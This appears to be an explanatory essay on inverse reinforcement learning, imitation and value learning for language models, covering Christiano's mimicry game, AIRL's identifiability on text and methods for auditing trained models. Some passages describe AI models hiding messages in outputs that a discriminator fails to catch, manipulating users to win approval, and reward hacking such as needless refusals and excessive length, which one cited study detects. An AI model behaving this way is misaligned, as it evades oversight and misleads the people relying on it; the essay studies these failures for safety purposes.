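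Uncertainty about what a user wants can change which action is best. Suppose a user asks an assistant to clear out some old drafts, and the assistant puts a 90 percent chance on "delete them" and 10 percent on "archive them". Deleting is worth 1 if the user wanted the drafts deleted and −20 if the user wanted them archived, so its expected value is 0.9 − 2, or −1.1. Asking first leads to the right action but subtracts 0.1, for a value of 0.9. Asking is therefore better, but an assistant that kept only its most likely guess would delete the drafts.

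### Imitation as a safety proposal

Paul Christiano proposed something more modest in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, an essay on the website Arbital. He wrote it soon after Goodfellow and colleagues introduced GANs, and he based the proposal on them. A human, Hugh, and an AI system, Arthur, each attempt the same task, and a second AI system, Eva, guesses which of them produced each output. Arthur's only objective is to make Eva guess wrong.

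Unlike an ordinary demonstrator, Hugh also adapts. He always completes the task, but he looks for a way of doing it that Eva will mistake for Arthur's. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, their behavior never matches and the method fails. But Hugh can adjust his approach to be more like Arthur's if Arthur can manage some human way of doing the task.

Christiano's main argument for safety was that nothing in this game optimises for effects on the world. Arthur and Eva are trained only on a guessing game, and Hugh does all the planning about consequences. If Eva can recognise a catastrophic action, it will attribute the action to Arthur, since Hugh would hardly ever take one. Training therefore discourages Arthur from catastrophic actions without giving it any goal of its own. Christiano also worried about AI systems that can manipulate a user but can't imitate one. If such a system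 learned by maximising people's approval, it could do so by manipulating them.

Christiano's companion essay, *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, compares the game with a nearly identical IRL algorithm that Pieter Abbeel and Ng published in 2004. Abbeel and Ng called their equivalent of Eva's classifier a "reward function", but stressed that it need not be the reward anyone cares about. Christiano preferred the term "classifier", and pointed out that their method never outperforms the expert and copies every quirk its features can measure.

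He also gave an example of how such a classifier can mislead. Suppose a person playing a video game sometimes collects a star, something the AI system can't learn to do. Eva may learn that anyone who collects a star is human. The system then keeps trying to collect stars and scores badly, even if it could have matched the person's score. Christiano proposed having the human player stop collecting stars and then retraining Eva.

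Christiano anticipated some later practice. He recommended training Eva against all of Arthur's earlier strategies, because otherwise the two can keep cycling through the same ones. Cai and colleagues found that their text policy did this when they removed the store of old answers. Christiano also thought the limit on imitation was less serious than it looked, because the people giving the demonstrations could use AI systems themselves. By the 2020s many of the "demonstrations" in text experiments did come from stronger models, though the aim was to make small models cheaper to train, not to keep them safe.

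### Sudoku and hidden messages

Another Arbital page, *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, compares adversarial training with scoring a model by the probability it gives to the human's actual answer. The page calls the second approach retrodiction, which for a language model is likelihood training.

An adversary can show when an imitation is bad in absolute terms. Suppose people always solve the Sudoku puzzles they are given. An imitator that can't solve them will produce wrong grids, which a discriminator can easily detect. A likelihood score is harder to interpret, because a loss of 3 per token might mean that the model is poor or that people answer the question in many different ways.

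The disadvantage is that an imitator can differ from people in ways that no available discriminator detects. In the page's example, an imitator produces convincing photographs of cat drawings with messages hidden in them. The discriminator accepts the photographs, so training never removes the messages.

The page is right in principle that likelihood training doesn't have this problem, but the protection is weak when the behaviour is rare. If half of a model's probability goes to photographs with hidden messages, at most half is left for the kind people make, which adds at least log 2, or 0.69, to the loss for each photograph. If only one in a thousand has a message, the increase is about 0.001, which nobody would notice in the total. An adversary would penalise even rare messages heavily, but only if it could detect them.

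Neither method guarantees that a model is a faithful copy. If a discriminator can't tell a model's output from the original, another judge still might. RAL's grant abstracts, for example, fooled biomedical experts more often than they fooled language models.

### Does AIRL's recovery theorem hold for text?

Once a plain discriminator can't tell the imitator from the demonstrator, it outputs 1/2 everywhere, which leaves no reward to inspect. AIRL's guarantee that its state-only reward g matches the true reward holds only in environments that Fu and colleagues call decomposable.

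Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C. An environment is decomposable if every state is linked to every other.

The reason for the condition is short. Suppose IRL recovers a state-only reward g that explains the behaviour as well as the true reward r does. Fu and colleagues show that the two must be related by

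g(s) = r(s) + γf(s') − f(s),

where f is some function of the state and, in a deterministic environment, s' is the next state. Neither g(s) nor r(s) depends on the next action, so f must have the same value at every state that can follow s. If chains of links connect all the states, f has one value everywhere, and g differs from r only by a constant. Cao and colleagues prove the converse for deterministic environments: if the links don't connect all the states, demonstrations can't determine the reward.

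Neither paper applies this test to text, so the argument here is derived from their definitions and is not a published result. The states are prefixes, and every prefix has exactly one parent, which is the same text without its last token. Two prefixes are therefore linked only if they are siblings, like "The color of the sky is blue" and "The color of the sky is grey". Chains of links connect no additional prefixes, because a sibling of a sibling is still a sibling. A prefix is never linked to its own continuation, so a tree of prefixes isn't decomposable.

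This leaves one free number for every prefix that has continuations. Anyone can add an amount to the reward for reaching the prefix and subtract it from the reward for each continuation. (With a discount factor below 1, the amount subtracted has to be slightly larger.) The table shows two rewards that differ in this way.

| Reward for reaching | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| "The color of the sky is" | 0 | 5 |
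| "The color of the sky is blue" | 2 | −3 |
| "The color of the sky is grey" | 1 | −4 |
| Total for "blue" | 2 | 2 |
| Total for "grey" | 1 | 1 |

Under the maximum-entropy model, a demonstrator with either reward writes "blue" about 73 percent of the time. But the first reward makes "blue" look like something the writer values, and the second makes it look like a penalty. If the rules changed so that a policy could collect its reward and stop at "is", the first reward would favour going on and the second would favour stopping.

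AIRL's restriction to state-only rewards doesn't help much with language models. For a robot, the restriction keeps the reward from depending on the action that led to a state. In text generation, the state is the prefix, which contains every token chosen so far, so a state-only reward can still score each token.

How a developer models the end of a text also matters. Sun and van der Schaar treat each finished text as a state of its own, and then the condition fails as described. If every finished text instead moves to a single shared end state, the reward is determined, apart from a harmless constant for the prompt. This is because a model can stop after any prefix, so the end state is a sibling of every continuation, and chains through it connect every state except the prompt. But this assumes that stopping is worth the same after every text, which a developer can't confirm from the demonstrations.

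*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) replaces decomposability with the condition that P − I has rank one less than the number of states, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities and I is the identity matrix. For text, this condition holds with a shared ending and fails with separate endings, as decomposability does, because each separate ending beyond the first lowers the rank by one. The paper also shows that recovering the reward on robots depends on the reinforcement-learning algorithm. Soft actor-critic, a popular one, left a trace of the policy in the learned reward, so the paper recommends learning the reward with PPO.

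The failure of the theorem matters less when the reward is used to train another text model. Appending a token works the same way in every text, and the extra terms cancel over a whole text, leaving little more than the log-probability that likelihood training already provides. R-AIRL's reward helped to choose among other models' solutions, although nothing guaranteed that it was the true reward. The ambiguity in the reward matters more to somebody who wants to learn from it which parts of a text the writer cared about. It also matters more for models that use tools, because a website or program then determines part of what comes next, and its behaviour can change.

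### Other sources of ambiguity

Without the state-only restriction, the problem is more general. Cao and colleagues prove that, for any policy, one can choose the long-run value of every state freely and find a reward that fits. This is possible because a prefix with 10,000 possible next tokens has 10,000 unknown rewards, but the policy gives only 9,999 independent probabilities, since they must add up to one. More text from the demonstrator does not supply the missing number at each prefix.

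They also describe how comparing two demonstrators who share a reward can determine it up to a constant, if the two act in sufficiently different environments or discount the future differently. A roboticist can vary the environment by changing a maze, but a language model's environment is fixed because choosing a word always appends it to the text. Ordinary text also doesn't show how much its writer discounted later sentences.

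*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses several kinds of data, including demonstrations and human comparisons, and finds that several rewards often fit equally well even with unlimited data. How much this matters depends on what the reward is used for. RLHF only needs to rank whole answers to the same prompt, so adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to that prompt does no harm.

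*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that demonstrations provide no information about the reward in situations the demonstrator never enters. Value learning was supposed to help in those situations, so the missing information has to come from assumptions about how the reward generalises.

### Values and mistakes

All these results assume that the demonstrator pursues the reward sensibly, but people often don't. Maximum-entropy IRL allows for random mistakes, but when somebody makes the same mistake again and again, it learns a reward that counts the result as something they wanted.

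Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether an observer could learn the reward and the pattern of mistakes together. They describe a person as a reward combined with a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward into behaviour. The observer knows exactly what the person will do in every situation and has to work backwards to the pair. These three pairs always fit:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
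| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Ignores the reward and does what the person does | 0 for everything |

The first pair describes the person as perfectly rational, the second as perfectly self-defeating and the third as indifferent to everything. Nobody would accept any of these as an account of a human being, but all three predict the person's behaviour without error, and observing the person in more environments doesn't rule any of them out.

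When theories fit equally well, people usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Any pair that fits has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. The three in the table contain almost nothing else, so they are close to the shortest possible. A realistic account, with goals, biases and limited memory, takes a longer program. Simplicity also can't distinguish a realistic account from one in which the person has the opposite goals but plans against them, because reversing both the goals and the planning adds almost nothing to the program.

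The paper acknowledges a weak point in its argument. Program length depends on the programming language, so the realistic account could be the shortest in a contrived language. The paper argues only that the result should hold in any reasonable language.

They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, their term for judgements about what counts as a mistake, because behaviour alone can't supply these. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they seem to share many of these assumptions, and researchers could try to build them in. But AIRL has no way to include any beyond its assumption that errors are random.

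*Data for IRL*, an online summary of a research project, gives everyday cases in which IRL may infer the wrong values from people's behavior. If a walker takes a long route because they don't know about a shortcut, IRL may infer that they like something along the way. If someone with an addiction takes a drug while wishing they didn't, IRL may infer that they care little about their health. People also follow social norms that conflict with their own values. The post suggests collecting data from many people and contexts and using better models of human decisions. One commenter was "quite skeptical of IRL as an alignment solution", partly because of these problems, and expected comparisons to work better.

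Adversarial training has the same difficulty more directly. Suppose 20 percent of the human answers to a question repeat a myth, and a well-trained policy repeats it only 5 percent of the time. The ideal discriminator's reward is log(0.20/0.05), or 1.39, for the myth and log(0.80/0.95), or −0.17, for the correct answer. Training then pushes an accurate policy towards the myth, because a policy can only be indistinguishable from people if it makes the same mistakes as often as they do.

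Comparisons can do better in this case, because a labeler may recognise the myth when a correct answer is shown next to it. But Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies. A labeler's choices are also behaviour, and a consistent preference for long or flattering answers could reflect a value or a mistake. RLHF makes its own normative assumption when it treats these choices as a noisy guide to what is good.

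### Recovering the objective of a trained model

Some researchers now use IRL to infer what a trained language model's behaviour is optimised for, rather than what people want. This is easier in one respect, because developers know roughly how RLHF turns a reward into a policy, whereas nobody knows how people turn their values into actions.

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to reconstruct the classifier from the models' outputs.

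One method takes pairs of outputs for the same prompt, one from the trained model and one from the original model. It fits a reward that scores the trained model's output higher, and doubles the penalty when the reward ranks a pair the wrong way round. The recovered rewards predicted human judgements of toxicity with up to 85 percent accuracy. Training new models with these rewards reduced toxicity about as much as training with the original classifier, or more.

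However, the choice of pairs made the task easier. The researchers paired non-toxic outputs from the trained model with toxic ones from the original, so the data already indicated what the model had been trained to do. An auditor who didn't know a company's training goal wouldn't have data selected this way.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), including several members of the same team, returned to the problem in *The Alignment Auditor*. They objected that earlier methods gave a single reward and could be overconfident about it. They instead used Bayesian IRL, which keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards. The reward is a weighted sum of features of the text, and every weight starts out uncertain. After each batch of pairs, they updated the weights using the Bradley–Terry rule, familiar from RLHF.

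Suppose the trained model's outputs in the first batch are always both politer and shorter. The data can't show whether training rewarded politeness or brevity, so the distribution over possible rewards still covers both possibilities. A second batch with long, polite outputs would narrow it. Bou, Patel and colleagues track this narrowing from batch to batch. They also use the remaining uncertainty to flag unfamiliar prompts, where the inferred reward is unreliable. Training a fresh model on the average inferred reward reduced toxicity about as much as training on the real reward.

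This is the closest that work on language models has come to the uncertainty value-learning researchers wanted. But if the chosen features don't capture part of the real objective, more data can narrow the distribution around a wrong answer. The main experiments also used a known objective and continuations of only 20 tokens.

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) look for reward hacking by training a network to pick out one answer from the RLHF-trained model among several from the original model. In the ideal case, the network's score for an answer is the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities plus a constant that depends on the prompt, much like the reward in DPO. The method needs only samples, so an auditor can use it without access to either model's probabilities. It also avoids the instability of AIRL, because both models stay fixed and no policy is trained against the network.

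Beigi and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder to split the score into contributions from individual features. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites another network's internal activity as a small number of active features. They looked for features that contributed unusually heavily to the score on a few known examples of reward hacking. In tests on excessive length, needless refusals and a simulated faulty reward, the recovered reward correlated at 0.89 or higher with the true one. More than 90 percent of the answers that the suspicious features flagged were hacked. Further training against those features reduced the hacking and kept the model's other abilities within 3 percent of their previous level.

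They accept that other rewards could explain the same behaviour and say they don't need the exact one. That is reasonable for an audit, because a reward that exposes a bad habit is useful even if it isn't unique. The need for known examples is a more serious limit, since an auditor would most like to find kinds of hacking that nobody has noticed yet.

### Assistance games with language models

The cooperative approach has also continued, usually under the name of assistance games. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies it to language-model agents that can ask a user questions before acting. The possible values of θ are ordinary-language descriptions of what the user might want, so a researcher no longer has to define the possible rewards as a list of numbers, as earlier systems required.

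The agent needs a model of how users behave to learn from their replies. The researchers sensibly made the test more realistic by giving the agent a model that differed from the program simulating the user. The difficulty has now moved to the user model, which contains the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann called for. If that model is poor, the agent will misinterpret people.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) studies a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes from blocks. The robot keeps a probability for each shape and updates it after every human move. A move's meaning depends on how the person acts overall. Choosing a block that fits only one shape is a strong hint if the person is trying to be understood, but a weaker one if they are working without thinking of the robot.

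Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) doubt that an assistant should infer a reward at all. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, they argue that both imitation and training on an inferred reward tend to produce assistants that finish the task by themselves. They instead train the assistant to increase the user's ability to bring about what they want, and to leave important decisions to the user. The training needs only existing text. In a study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78 percent of the time. They also accepted its suggestions more often, although it made 38 percent fewer. The study was small, but it suggests that an assistant can respect people's choices without a detailed theory of their values.

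### Much was lost, or little

The argument that value learning lost a lot rests mainly on research that didn't happen. Text is an enormous record of human behaviour, and IRL was the branch of machine learning designed to explain behaviour. Yet for years after the 2018 experiments, hardly anyone tested a reward learned from human text separately from its policy. If that work had continued, researchers might now know much more about which human goals they can recover from text and which mistakes get in the way.

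RLHF also made people's approval the reward, so a policy can gain by misleading them. Christiano's mimicry game was meant to avoid this risk. An ordinary reward model outputs a single number with no estimate of its uncertainty. If it is frozen, it also can't adapt when the policy finds new ways to exploit it, whereas a discriminator that keeps training can.

One can argue that value learning lost little, because AIRL could not have achieved most of the field's aims. It gives one reward with no measure of uncertainty, and it can't separate values from systematic mistakes. On text, its recovery theorem holds only under a special assumption about endings, and likelihood training already supplies the part of the reward that the data determine.

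Developers still train language models to imitate demonstrations before applying RLHF. They could stop there and keep much of the safety that Christiano described, but they want models that do better than their demonstrators. They would have moved beyond pure imitation for that reason whichever imitation method they had used.

Uncertainty is also returning through research on RLHF. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) uses it to choose the most informative answers for people to compare. Combined with continual retraining of the reward model, this could reduce the data needed 1,000-fold compared with RLHF that collects comparisons in advance. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) draws on a growing literature about reward models that make cautious estimates where they are uncertain. These methods mostly use uncertainty to train better models, while building an assistant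 that stays unsure of its user's wishes and asks before it acts is still a separate line of work.

The second case is stronger if the question is only about AIRL. The best-supported benefit that adversarial imitation could have provided is a reward that is updated as the policy changes, and developers can get part of that by collecting new comparisons during training. The larger losses, explicit uncertainty and a serious account of human error, belonged to the wider programme of value learning and were never part of AIRL. That programme lost attention when RLHF proved good enough to build products with.
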